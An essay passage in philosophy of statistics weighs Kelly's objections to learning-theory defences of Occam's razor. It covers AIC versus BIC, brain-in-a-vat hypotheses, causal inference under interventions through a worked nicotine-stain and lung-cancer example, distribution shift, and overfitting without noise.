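Yang's theorem supports Kelly's distinction between the two aims more firmly than the God's-gift case does, because the theorem is about how methods behave as samples grow without limit, whereas the God's-gift case could be a peculiarity of small samples.

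Applied statisticians also have to choose between predicting well and finding the true theory. Aho (2017), writing for ecologists, considers it incorrect to use inconsistent methods to test whether a quantity has one exact value, such as zero. Forster (2002), in *The new science of simplicity*, finds no criterion that predicts best everywhere. AIC does better than BIC when the extra parameters remove a lot of bias, and worse when they remove little. According to Sober, Forster argues that the charge of inconsistency against AIC rests on an inappropriate definition of predictive accuracy. That seems a fair defence of AIC for prediction, since the estimated means do converge, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which means are zero.

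BIC's consistency is at least the right kind of result for the link Kelly wanted between simplicity and truth, because it concerns the true theory. But Kelly and Mayo-Wilson object that consistency alone doesn't constrain what a method recommends in the short run. A method that preferred complex theories for the first thousand observations and followed BIC from then on would be just as consistent.

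### Brains in vats

In the cases so far, the true theory and its rival make slightly different predictions, but in Harman and Kulkarni's argument against the sceptic, the scientific theory makes exactly the same predictions as the brain-in-a-vat theory that imitates it.

In their version of structural risk minimisation, a hypothesis's score depends only on its empirical risk and on where the researcher places its class in the ordering. The scientific theory and its imitation fit every possible sample equally well, so they always have the same empirical risk. Which one scores better therefore depends entirely on where the researcher places their classes.

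Kelly and Mayo-Wilson object strongly to the assumption that all brain-in-a-vat hypotheses are equally simple. They can find no basis for it in the method's reliability, either for prediction or for finding true theories. Under the ordering that Harman and Kulkarni assume, the researcher concludes that we are not brains in vats no matter what anyone observes, which Kelly and Mayo-Wilson call dogmatic. Vapnik leaves the choice of ordering almost entirely to the researcher. Someone who ranked the vat theories ahead of the scientific ones would reach the opposite conclusion by the same method and would predict exactly as well.

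The scientific theory and the vat theory make the same predictions, so they count as one hypothesis in learning theory, and any bound on its risk holds under both. Harman and Kulkarni claim only that we "may have reason" to reject the vat theory, and someone who already counts simplicity as a reason for belief could agree. But that reason doesn't come from the theory of risk.

Sober, who defends simplicity as an aid to prediction, agrees with Kelly here. Following the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, Sober argues that the justification for using simplicity to choose between theories with different predictions doesn't apply when the theories make the same predictions. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson acknowledge that Kelly's own account doesn't rule out the sceptical hypothesis that we are brains in vats either, and they think no argument from reliability could.

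### Prediction as an aim in its own right

Sober accepts that a false theory can predict better than a true one, and thinks this helps explain how scientists test hypotheses. In *Instrumentalism, Parsimony, and the Akaike Framework*, Sober (2002) points out that scientists often test hypotheses they know are false, and often decline to reject them. Biologists, for example, test whether the DNA of two lineages has changed at exactly the same rate since they split from a common ancestor, though hardly anyone could believe the rates are exactly equal. These tests would be pointless if they were meant to find out whether the hypothesis is true, but they make sense if biologists want to know whether a model with one rate will predict new data better than a model with two.

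The philosopher Ernest Nagel argued that it makes no difference whether science aims at truth or at accurate prediction, because true theories predict best. Sober replies that a true theory is sure to predict best only if it specifies the value of every parameter. Scientists normally have to fit a model's adjustable parameters to a sample, and the true model can then predict worse than a false one.

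Sober (2023), in *Realism, Empiricism, Instrumentalism*, illustrates this with two vast fields of corn. A researcher measures 100 plants from each field and finds average heights of 69 and 65 inches. In the Null model, the fields have the same average height. The Diff model allows the averages to differ, and its best-fitting version has a difference of 4 inches. Null is surely false, since two vast fields won't have exactly the same average, but it may still predict new samples better than Diff.

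Whether a researcher using AIC chooses Null depends on how much plant heights vary within each field. If the standard deviation is 8 inches, the researcher will choose Null when the two sample averages are within 1.6 inches of each other. With Sober's gap of 4 inches, the standard deviation would have to be above 20 inches. So the example works only if the heights vary a lot or the gap is smaller, but the principle is sound.

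Sober's slogan for this position is "instrumentalism for models, realism for fitted models." A researcher can choose Null over Diff as a tool for prediction while knowing that Null is false. But when the researcher compares the fitted models, one with 67 inches for both fields and the other with 69 and 65, the judgment is about which is closer to the truth in the Kullback–Leibler sense. In the 2023 paper, Sober adds that true theories and predictively accurate ones are both legitimate goals, and that the same scientist may pursue different goals in different problems.

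Sober's reply shows that it can be rational to prefer a theory one knows to be false, and that statisticians often do so for good reason in their ordinary work. Kelly would accept this, but it leaves the conclusion of his argument standing. Sober agrees that scientists sometimes want to know which theory is true, and something else has to explain why simplicity helps them find out.

But Sober's examples raise a difficulty for Kelly. If simple theories were always as certainly false as Null is, the most complex theory would always be the true one, and nobody looking for the truth would need Occam's razor. Sober makes a similar point about lines and parabolas, arguing that to think a coefficient is more likely to be exactly zero than not is like expecting a dart thrown at a mile-long line to land exactly at its beginning.

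The comparison is persuasive for the heights of corn plants but less so for causes. Ashtrays could quite plausibly have no effect at all on the lungs, and whether they do is a reasonable scientific question. Kelly's puzzle is most pressing in cases like this, where the effect could be exactly zero and a small effect could easily be mistaken for zero.

In the online notebook *Occam's Razor* (2016), the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who discloses being a friend of Kelly's, describes Kelly's work as nearly the only justification of the razor that doesn't beg the question, "change the subject" or make massive assumptions about the world. Whether Sober changes the subject depends on which problem a justification is supposed to solve. Belot (2016), in *Sober as a Judge*, a review of Sober's book *Ockham's Razors*, quotes Sober's own statement of the hard problem, which is to explain why one theory's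 being simpler than another tells us anything about the way the world is. By that standard, the argument from AIC is a partial answer, because it gives a reason to think one fitted curve is probably closer to the true distribution than another but doesn't settle which causes or terms are real.

Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* is closer to Kelly on the value of prediction. Norton notes that the Greek myth of Demeter and Persephone correctly predicted the return of fertile and barren seasons year after year. In some problems there is nothing left to predict. For example, archaeologists who have mapped all the bone fragments at a site may still want to know whether the fragments came from one source or two.

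But Norton thinks the usual defence of AIC, as a guide to predictive accuracy, undersells it. The derivation assumes that the model contains the true distribution, and the quantity AIC estimates is highest for exactly that distribution. So Norton argues that AIC should be justified in terms of truth.

In Norton's example, a researcher tosses a coin 100 times and uses AIC to choose between two models. One fixes the chance of heads at one half, and the other lets the researcher estimate it. AIC favours the fixed model when there are between 43 and 57 heads. A fair coin will give a number outside that range about 13% of the time, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that it is biased. A coin whose chance of heads is 0.51 will give a number inside the range about 86% of the time, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that it is fair. In both cases the estimated chance of heads will usually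 be close to the true one. So AIC is aimed at the truth about the distribution, as Norton says, but it is a poor way to find out whether the coin is fair, which is the kind of question Kelly's objection concerns.

Norton also thinks that Forster and Sober drew too broad a lesson from AIC when they extended it to cases such as the choice between Copernican and Ptolemaic astronomy. The model selection literature solves the specific problem of finding a true relation behind random noise, but the astronomers' preference for simplicity didn't essentially depend on noise.

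Philosophers sometimes extend the argument to their own theories. They may prefer, say, a metaphysics with fewer kinds of entity, and defend the preference by pointing to the success of simplicity in science. McIntyre (2026), in *Parsimony and Overfitting*, argues that this defence treats two uses of parsimony as one. The "non-ideal" use protects against overfitting, and science supports it strongly, because complex models tend to fit noise that has no bearing on prediction. But philosophers' data are mostly intuitions, and McIntyre argues that when intuitions are unreliable the cause is usually systematic bias, which simplicity doesn't protect against. If an instrument always reads 0.3 too high, a line fitted to its readings will be 0.3 too high as well, and choosing it over a wavy curve won't remove the error. Philosophers therefore need what McIntyre calls "ideal" parsimony, which would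 favour the simpler theory even without any noise, and McIntyre finds only weak support for it in science.

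## Prediction after an action changes the data

Someone who cares only about prediction could accept Kelly's first objection and keep using simple theories. The second objection is a problem even for that person. A bound on risk covers new cases from the distribution that produced the sample. But people act on their beliefs, and an action can change the distribution, in which case the bound no longer covers the cases they care about.

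In the 2005 draft, Kelly says that the sampling distribution is good only for prediction, whereas we can use a true theory, such as one describing the true causal pathways, to determine what would happen if circumstances were different.

### Nicotine-stained clothes

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson have their own version of the ashtray example, with nicotine stains on people's clothes in place of ashtrays and a government laundry policy in place of the ban. They give no figures, so suppose half the people in a town smoke. Suppose also that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have stained clothes, and that 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers get lung cancer, whether or not their clothes are stained. A town of 1,000 people then looks like this.

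| Clothes | Smokers | Non-smokers | Lung cancers | Cancer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained | 450 | 50 | 91 | 18.2% |
| Unstained | 50 | 450 | 19 | 3.8% |
| All | 500 | 500 | 110 | 11% |

A researcher who records only stains and cancers will, with enough data, learn to predict a cancer rate of 18.2% for people with stains and 3.8% for people without. No rule that uses only stains can predict better. If the government then launders everyone's clothes, nobody has stains any more, so the rule predicts 38 cancers in a population of 1,000 people. There will be 110, because the laundering hasn't changed who smokes.

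Both of the researcher's estimates were exactly right for the town before the policy, and a larger sample from that period would only have confirmed them. Neither overfitting nor underfitting therefore explains this mistake.

The mistake is hard to see in the rule's risk either. The average squared error rises only from 0.093 to 0.103, because most of the error in both cases comes from not knowing which individuals will fall ill. A government that looked only at risk might conclude that the rule still worked fairly well after the policy, although its forecast was wrong by a factor of three.

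### Observing clean clothes and washing them

The figure of 3.8% is the cancer rate among people who happen to have clean clothes. The government needs the rate among people whose clothes it has cleaned. Statisticians write the first as P(cancer | clean), the probability of cancer *conditional* on clean clothes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation P(cancer | do(clean)) for the second, the probability after an *intervention* that makes the clothes clean. Both are averages of the rates for smokers and non-smokers, but with different weights:

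P(cancer | clean) = 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.038

P(cancer | do(clean)) = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11

Before the policy, clean clothes are evidence that a person doesn't smoke, since only one in ten people with clean clothes smokes. The laundry removes that evidence without changing anyone's habits, so afterwards half the people with clean clothes smoke.

Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003) describe the general method in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*. A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. The researcher writes the joint probability of all the variables as a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes. In the town, this product is P(smoking) × P(stains | smoking) × P(cancer | smoking). To predict the effect of setting a variable, the researcher replaces that variable's factor with the chosen value and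 leaves the other factors alone. The laundry therefore changes only the middle factor.

The recipe works only if the diagram is right. Suppose that nicotine in the cloth caused the cancers by passing through the skin, and that smoking mattered only because it stained clothes. Stains and cancers could then occur together exactly as often as they do in the table, but washing the clothes would cut the cancer rate to 3.8%. A researcher who recorded only stains and cancers could never tell the two theories apart, however large the sample. Yet the choice between them matters for policy, because they predict different numbers of cancers after washing, 38 and 110. No one has to choose a policy that depends on the sceptic's brain-in-a-vat hypothesis, which also matches its rival on every observation.

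Seeking low risk can also lead a researcher to the wrong variable. Suppose the researcher asks people whether they smoke, and a third of the smokers deny it. The cancer rate is 20% among those who admit to smoking and 6.5% among everyone else. A rule that uses these answers has an average squared error of 0.0939, slightly worse than 0.0927 for the rule that uses stains. The two rules are equally simple, so a researcher with plenty of data would choose the stains. But the rule that uses people's answers still forecasts 110 cancers after the laundry, because washing clothes doesn't change what people say.

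### Inferring causes from data

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson think a more promising approach to policy is to infer a causal theory from the data and calculate predictions from it. They suggest that one such prediction is that tooth polish does not cure cancer. They cite methods that look for patterns of dependence and independence among the variables, developed by Pearl and by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines.

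In the town, people with stains get cancer more often than people without. But among smokers, cancer is equally common with and without stains, and the same is true among non-smokers. If stains caused cancer, the rates within each group would normally differ. A diagram with an extra arrow from stains to cancer could still fit the data, but only if that arrow had no effect, so the method leaves it out. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson point out that all of these methods have some such bias toward theories with fewer causes, which they find reminiscent of Ockham's razor. Unlike Vapnik's penalty on capacity, this bias helps to decide which causes are real.

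Sometimes the methods can establish a cause without an experiment. Robins and colleagues describe a pattern among three variables that occur in order, such as the local price of cigarettes, smoking and cancer. Suppose all three are correlated, but price is unrelated to cancer among people who smoke the same amount. If a hidden trait caused both the smoking and the cancer, people who smoked heavily despite high prices would tend to have more of the trait than people who smoked heavily where cigarettes were cheap. Price would then be related to cancer among equally heavy smokers. Since it isn't, someone using the method would conclude that smoking causes cancer.

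This reasoning depends on an assumption that Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines call *faithfulness*. Under this assumption, two variables are independent because an arrow is missing, not because two effects happen to cancel out. Robins and colleagues give an example in which smoking raises a measure of disease by 0.72, in standard units. A hidden factor raises smoking by 0.9 and lowers disease by 0.8, so the correlation between smoking and disease is 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0. A researcher who saw no correlation and assumed faithfulness would conclude that smoking was harmless.

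Near-cancellations are harder to dismiss than an exact cancellation, which would be a remarkable coincidence. If the hidden factor lowers disease by 0.79 instead, the correlation is 0.009, and a researcher would need about 97,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting it with a standard test. At 0.799, the correlation is 0.0009 and the required sample is about 9.7 million people. The effect of smoking is the same in every case.

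Robins and colleagues distinguish two kinds of consistency. A test is *pointwise consistent* if, whatever the truth is, its chance of giving a wrong answer goes to zero as the sample grows. It is *uniformly consistent* if a single sample size can make that chance small for every possible truth, setting aside effects smaller than some chosen size. They prove that when there may be hidden common causes, pointwise consistent tests for a causal effect exist but uniformly consistent ones don't. At any sample size, a large causal effect can produce data practically indistinguishable from data with no effect, even if faithfulness holds. Measuring more variables doesn't remove the problem if hidden common causes are still possible. If the researcher doesn't know the order in which the variables occur, the problem can arise even without hidden common causes.

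The causal methods are also pointwise consistent partly because in some cases they give no answer. If smoking and disease are the only variables and they are correlated, the test is inconclusive, because a hidden common cause could explain the correlation.

So the inference that Kelly and Mayo-Wilson recommend does not come with a sample size that the researcher can calculate in advance, which is the guarantee that makes learning theory attractive. They acknowledge this, citing an earlier version of the result. Learning theory itself offers that guarantee only for classes of rules with limited capacity. Harman and Kulkarni note that no method can fix in advance how much data it needs to come close to the best possible rule of any kind. But the consequences differ. A rule that nearly matches the best one on the sampling distribution will predict new cases from that distribution nearly as well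 as the best one does. In the causal case, a deadly habit can produce nearly the same data as a harmless one.

Stronger assumptions can restore the guarantee. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2003) proposes two strengthened forms of faithfulness under which the usual methods, in some cases with modifications, are uniformly consistent for models made of equations like those above. The idea is to exclude near-cancellations as well as exact ones. If a researcher could assume that a real effect never leaves a correlation below 0.05, about 3,100 people would be enough in the smoking example. The researcher has to set this minimum from knowledge of the subject, because the data can't rule out a real effect whose correlation is too small to detect. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects* (Spirtes and Zhang, 2014) obtains a similar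 guarantee under a different assumption.

None of this explains why preferring fewer causes should work better than some other preference when the causal truth might be complicated. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson raise that question, and Kelly tries to answer it with his account of minimizing changes of mind.

### Acting without the true theory

Many actions leave the relevant distribution alone. If a clinic invites people with stained clothes for a scan, it acts on the rule's prediction, but the scan doesn't change who has stains or who has cancer, so the forecast of 18.2% is what the clinic needs. Sorting letters by machine at a post office doesn't change the distribution either, at least until people change their handwriting to suit the machine. Kelly claims only that actions *can* alter the distribution, which is enough for his objection, but the objection doesn't apply to these cases.

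Even when an action does change the distribution, the government may not need a causal theory, because it could sample from the distribution that its policy creates. It could launder the clothes of 1,000 people chosen at random and wait. By Hoeffding's inequality, the cancer rate among them has at least a 95% chance of being within 4.3 percentage points of the rate that the policy would produce for everyone. A result near 11% would rule out the forecast of 3.8%.

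Robins and colleagues make the corresponding point about causal tests. Assigning a treatment at random removes the influence of hidden causes on who gets it, so uniformly consistent tests exist for randomised experiments. With experimental data, learning theory's argument for simplicity also applies to policy. A government that wants separate forecasts for every combination of age, job and neighbourhood can overfit the results of the experiment, and a simpler class of rules will help prevent that.

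So acting well requires only correct predictions under the intervention in question, not the true theory. But the experiment covers only one intervention. The government can't use it to predict the effect of banning cigarettes, whereas the true causal theory implies a cancer rate of 2% if everyone stops smoking. For some policies an experiment would be unethical or impossible, and the government has to rely on a theory.

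A partly false theory may be good enough to guide some actions. Someone who believes that nicotine itself causes lung cancer will correctly predict that giving up cigarettes reduces the risk. The same person will also expect nicotine patches to cause lung cancer, which is wrong. How much of a theory has to be true depends on how many different actions it has to guide.

### Learning when the distribution shifts

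Sterkenburg treats Kelly's point about action as a concern about the scope of learning theory, and notes that machine-learning researchers now pay more attention to changes in the distribution. This reply is right about the mathematics. But a researcher who relies on the argument for simplicity has to judge whether a new problem falls within that scope, and can't tell from the sample whether future cases will come from the same source.

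The difficulty can arise even if nobody acts. The 2026 sequel gives the example of a classifier that identifies seabass in pictures from a river camera, using the size of the main object and the brightness of the picture. If the researcher collects the sample over a few summer days, the classifier may fail in winter, when the pictures are darker. Sterkenburg writes there that such a *distribution shift* threatens the stability of the definition of true risk itself, because the risk no longer refers to a single distribution. Experts also disagree about how often the assumption of independent, identically distributed draws is realistic.

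One response is to extend the bounds. If errors lie between 0 and 1, a rule's risk under a new distribution is at most its risk under the old one plus the distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. In the town, that distance is one half, because half the people had stains before the laundry and nobody has them afterwards. The bound on the average squared error is 0.093 + 0.5, or about 0.59. A rule that always answered "50%" would have an error of 0.25, so the bound is useless. In 2010 Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a refined version that counts only the differences that the hypothesis class can detect, but in the laundry case that distance is also one half. The government also can't calculate either distance unless it already knows what the policy will do.

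Another way to handle shifts is to use a causal model and treat each shift as an intervention. The laundry changes one factor in the product, P(stains | smoking), and leaves P(smoking) and P(cancer | smoking) as they were. Someone with the right model has to revise only the factor that changed. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) finds that causal models adapt much faster when the intervention is on the cause.

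A researcher can also use shifts to find causes. Suppose a second town is like the first except that only 30% of its people smoke. The cancer rate among people with stains is 18.2% in the first town and 16.3% in the second. Among people without stains, it is 3.8% in the first and 2.8% in the second. In both towns, it is 20% among smokers and 2% among non-smokers. The relation between smoking and cancer stays the same while the relation between stains and cancer changes, which suggests that smoking is the cause.

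In 2016 Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned this idea into a method called *invariant causal prediction*. The researcher tests every set of variables to see whether the outcome depends on it in the same way in all the settings, and keeps only the variables that belong to every set that passes. With a probability the researcher chooses in advance, every variable kept is a direct cause. The method requires that no difference between the settings, such as polluted air in one town, affects the outcome directly. It is cautious, and often no variables are kept at all. If the towns differed only in how often people washed their clothes, the cancer rate would be 11% in both, and the method couldn't identify smoking as a cause.

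### How much causal knowledge robustness requires

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask whether someone could predict well under many interventions without knowing the causes. They consider an agent, human or artificial, that finds out which change has taken place and must choose well without further training. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment and who must judge their risks straight away. The agent's *regret* is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible.

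Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent's regret is low after every local intervention and every random mixture of local interventions, then its decisions are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the variables that affect its payoff. A local intervention changes a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, as when everyone takes up smoking. The reconstructed model approaches the true one as the regret goes to zero.

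The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a clinic screens the whole town whenever it expects more than 10% of people to get cancer. With probability q everyone smokes, and otherwise nobody gets cancer. The expected rate is 20% times q, so a clinic that always chooses correctly will begin screening when q passes one half. An observer who finds that turning point can work out that the cancer rate among smokers is 20%. Other mixtures reveal the other probabilities and the direction of the arrows. An observer could also detect a clinic that relied on the stains, because after the laundry it would expect a rate of 3.8% and wrongly stop screening.

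This gives Kelly considerable support. Choosing well across a wide enough range of policies requires the causal structure, or something from which an observer could recover it, and low risk on one distribution doesn't provide that. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough for low regret.

But the theorem requires good decisions after interventions on every relevant variable, including hidden ones, which is far more than any government faces when it considers one laundry policy. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, weak causal links may be impossible to recover, so the agent can do well while being wrong about some small effects. The theorem holds for almost all decision problems, except those where the probabilities happen to balance exactly. It doesn't show how an agent could acquire the causal model, or whether a preference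 for simple theories would help.

The 2024 proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. The clinic's screening fits this assumption, but the laundry policy doesn't if the government is the agent. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such cases, and according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do influence the environment.

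Less demanding goals require less knowledge. A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), shows that adapting to changes in the environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an environment that stays the same. An agent whose goals depend only on the immediate result of each action can behave optimally without learning how its actions change the environment.

Learning under shift is still an open problem. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) describes shifts and interventions as a central challenge even for systems that predict images very well, because their internal variables often correspond poorly to the underlying causes. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) gives a method for planning when the shift itself is unknown. The planner treats possible shifts as interventions on a causal model and tracks how likely each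 one is, along with the state of the world.

The benefit of writing down the causal structure seems to depend on what the learner can observe. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared a model that contained the causal graph with one that did not. The graph helped when the models could see only part of the situation, but when they could see all of it, the model without the graph predicted just as well under shift. Learning carried over to new conditions only if the causal mechanisms stayed the same and the interventions were not too strong.

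## Whether overfitting depends on noise

In the third objection, Kelly claims in the 2008 chapter that the story about overfitting depends essentially on noise in the data. Kelly demands a connection between simplicity and true theories that doesn't depend on randomness, since the razor seems "no less compelling" in deterministic settings, as Kelly wrote in 2007. For example, physicists work out which quantities are conserved by looking at which particle reactions occur. Each reaction either occurs or doesn't, and physicists still look for the simplest set of laws that accounts for the list.

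The claim could be false even if the demand is reasonable, so the two need separate answers. Kelly's 2008 chapter refers to noise, while Mayo-Wilson and Kelly refer to "randomness in the underlying observations", which is broader. For example, the characters that reach the computer may be chosen at random even when every label is exact. Trouble can also arise without any randomness if the true law lies outside the hypothesis class, as when someone fits straight lines to a parabola.

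### Exact readings from a parabola

One simple case supports Kelly. Suppose the true law is y = x² + 1, and a researcher takes exact readings of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 17 at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, then fits a polynomial of degree at most four. Only one such polynomial passes through all five points, and it is y = x² + 1, with coefficients of zero on x³ and x⁴. So the fit returns the true law, even though the researcher allowed for two more powers of x than necessary.

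If the instrument reads 0.1 too high at x = 0, 2 and 4 and 0.1 too low at x = 1 and 3, the degree-four curve passes through the erroneous readings. At x = 5 it gives 29.1, where the true value is 26, so errors of 0.1 in the readings produce an error of 3.1 in the prediction. The best-fitting parabola gives 26.2. Lecturers often introduce overfitting with a case like this. Lin's *Hazard of Overfitting* and Abu-Mostafa's *Overfitting* (2012) both fit a fourth-degree polynomial to five slightly noisy points from a simple curve. Kelly's claim is a fair description of these cases.

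But the exact readings were harmless only because there were enough of them. Without the reading at x = 4, the other four fit y = x² + 1, and they also fit

y = x² + 1 + k·x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

for any value of k. With k = 1 the curve gives 41 at x = 4, where the true value is 17. Norton has a rule for such cases, which takes the number of points a curve hits and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters in its class. A class can single out one curve only if the score is zero or more. Here parabolas score 4 − 3 = 1 and degree-four curves score 4 − 5 = −1, so the simpler class wins without any noise.

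Norton offers the rule as a simplified analogy for AIC and notes that the unique curve is sure to be the true one only if the true curve belongs to the class. If the law were really the curve with k = 1, only one parabola would fit the four readings, and it would be false. Kelly's original puzzle therefore arises even with perfect instruments.

### Capacity without noise

Learning theory has a more general version of the same point. Suppose again that the computer records 20 yes-or-no features of each character, but now the labels contain no errors and the right rule is a *conjunction*, which requires some features, forbids others and ignores the rest. The researcher picks any conjunction that agrees with every example. How many random examples does the researcher need to be 95% confident that the chosen rule errs on no more than 5% of new characters?

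A bad rule, one that errs on more than 5% of characters, agrees with a single random example less than 95% of the time. The chance that it agrees with 500 in a row is below 0.95⁵⁰⁰, or about 7 in a trillion. There are about 3.5 billion conjunctions, so the chance that any bad one survives all 500 examples is at most about 2.5%. The usual form of the bound, which Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, apply to noise-free problems, is slightly more cautious. For N rules, an error of at most ε and a probability of failure of at most δ, it asks for

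m = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. For the conjunctions this is almost exactly 500.

If the researcher allows every possible way of sorting characters into Qs and others, there are 2^1,048,576 rules, because twenty features give 1,048,576 possible characters. The same formula then requires about 14.5 million examples, nearly 14 times the number of possible characters.

The bound is loose here, but overfitting is still a real problem. A researcher with 500 examples has seen fewer than one in 2,000 of the possible characters, and the rules that agree with the examples include every possible labelling of the others. If all characters are equally common, someone who memorises the examples and guesses the rest needs about 2.4 million examples to bring the expected error down to 5%. Both problems have exact labels and the same sampling, and they differ only in the capacity of the class.

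Sterkenburg notes that computational learning theorists, who also study how much computation learning requires, normally assume that the class contains a rule with zero risk. Kelly's 2005 draft rejects computational learning theory's argument for the razor, but for a different reason, to do with which small sets of rules count as simple.

Noise does make overfitting worse. Under the general risk bound, which allows for noise, it takes about 5,100 examples to narrow the margin for the conjunctions to 0.05, ten times as many as under the noise-free bound. In a lecture, Chan (2020) lists noise as one cause of overfitting, along with a complex target and a shortage of data.

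Mingard and colleagues ran a small noise-free experiment. They used functions of seven yes-or-no features, which have 128 possible inputs. They showed each learner the correct answers for 64 inputs and tested it on the other 64. One learner picked at random from the roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ functions that fit the first half perfectly, and it did no better than chance on the second half.

They then limited the learner to functions below a certain complexity, measured by how much a function's list of outputs could be compressed. If the limit was below the true function's complexity, the learner usually couldn't fit the examples. Its error on new inputs was lowest when the limit matched the true function's complexity, and grew in proportion to the limit above that point. This is the classic pattern of underfitting followed by overfitting, and it appeared even though the data contained no noise.

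In *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning* (2012), Domingos calls it a common misconception that noise causes overfitting. He accepts that noise can aggravate the problem but says that severe overfitting also happens without it. His example is a classifier that answers yes only to the exact positive examples it has already seen. It gets all of those examples right and every new positive case wrong, whether or not the data are noisy. The memoriser that von Luxburg and Schölkopf describe fails in the same way, also with exact labels.

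Overfitting only requires that a hypothesis fit the sample better than some rival with lower risk, and that rival need not be the true rule. A defender of Kelly could reply that the noise-free cases aren't quite overfitting, because if the labels are exact and the class contains the true rule, nothing can fit the sample better than the truth does. That is a real difference from the noisy parabola, but a hypothesis can still fit better than a false rule with lower risk. Suppose the Qs are exactly the characters with a closed loop and a tail, and that "has a tail" is wrong about 5% of characters. On 500 examples that rule makes about 25 mistakes. A learner that memorises the examples and guesses elsewhere makes none on those examples, but it gets half of the new characters wrong.

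### Laws outside the class

In 1901 the mathematician Carl Runge published an example that involves no random sampling. The law is y = 1/(1 + 25x²), a smooth hump that is 1 at x = 0 and falls to about 0.04 at x = −1 and x = 1. Suppose a researcher takes eleven exact readings at equal intervals from x = −1 to x = 1 and fits a degree-ten polynomial, which passes through all eleven points. Near x = 0.94 the true value is 0.04, but the polynomial gives 1.96.

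If new values of x are equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, the polynomial's average squared error is about 0.34. The best-fitting parabola misses all eleven readings, but its average squared error is only about 0.04. More readings don't help if the degree rises to match. With 21 readings and degree 20, the polynomial's largest error is about 60.

Two features of the example limit what it proves, though neither involves noise. The law isn't a polynomial, whereas Kelly's own polynomial problem assumes that the true law is one. The readings are also evenly spaced. If the researcher crowds the eleven readings towards the ends in a suitable pattern, the largest error of the degree-ten curve falls to about 0.11.

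In the same lecture, Abu-Mostafa gives an example in which the target is a polynomial of degree 50 and the data contain no noise. A second-degree fit has an error of 0.12 on new points, and a tenth-degree fit has an error of 7,680. Abu-Mostafa attributes this to *deterministic noise*, the part of the target that the class can't capture. A flexible curve bends to follow that part at the sampled points and misses the target between them, much as it would if it were following instrument errors. Unlike ordinary noise, deterministic noise depends on the class the researcher chose, and it doesn't vary between readings at the same x.

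The 2005 draft explains overfitting by the variance of an estimate, meaning how much it changes from one sample to the next. Random sampling can produce that variance without any noise in the outcomes. In a standard textbook exercise, the true law is y = sin(πx), x is drawn at random between −1 and 1, and the researcher sees two exact readings. Predicting the average of the two readings everywhere gives an expected squared error of 0.75, while drawing the line through the two points gives 1.90. The class of lines contains every constant, and its best member has an error of only 0.20, against 0.50 for the best constant. The fitted line still does worse because it varies much more with where the two points fall.

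Counting deterministic noise as noise wouldn't help Kelly's objection, even if it could rescue his claim. Deterministic noise is a mismatch between a law and a class, so it occurs as easily in deterministic settings as in any other. This broader definition also doesn't cover the conjunctions, where the class contains the true rule and there is no noise of either kind.

### Fitting the noise without much harm

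A curve can follow the noise in its sample exactly and still predict very well, so noise is not what makes overfitting harmful. Suppose a researcher has 100 noisy readings from the line y = 1 + 2x, with x between 0 and 4 and a noise standard deviation of 0.15. The researcher fits a line, then adds a spike 0.001 wide at each reading, just tall enough to reach it. The resulting curve has no error on the sample. The spikes cover only 2.5% of the range, so the curve's average squared error on new readings is less than 1% worse than the line's.

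Large neural networks do something comparable to fitting spikes. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues assigned labels to photographs at random and found that standard image-recognition networks could learn all the random labels. Networks of the same kind, trained on the correct labels, recognised new photographs well. Because these networks had enough capacity to fit any labelling of the sample, a bound based on capacity gives no useful guarantee for them.

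The effect can be calculated exactly for ordinary regression. Suppose an outcome is pure noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and a researcher with 100 cases tries to predict it from irrelevant measurements, each normally distributed. The best prediction is always zero. With fewer than 100 measurements per case, one fit is best, but with more than 100, infinitely many fits match every outcome exactly, and the researcher picks the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. The table shows the expected squared distance between the researcher's prediction and zero.

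| Measurements | Fits the sample exactly | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 0.11 |
| 50 | No | 1.0 |
| 90 | No | 10 |
| 110 | Yes | 11 |
| 200 | Yes | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | Yes | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | Yes | 0.01 |

The error is worst when there are about as many measurements as cases. It falls as more measurements are added, and with 1,000 the researcher fits all the noise and predicts as well as someone who used ten. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern *double descent*. The descent is "double" because, when there is something to learn, the error also falls at the start, before it rises.

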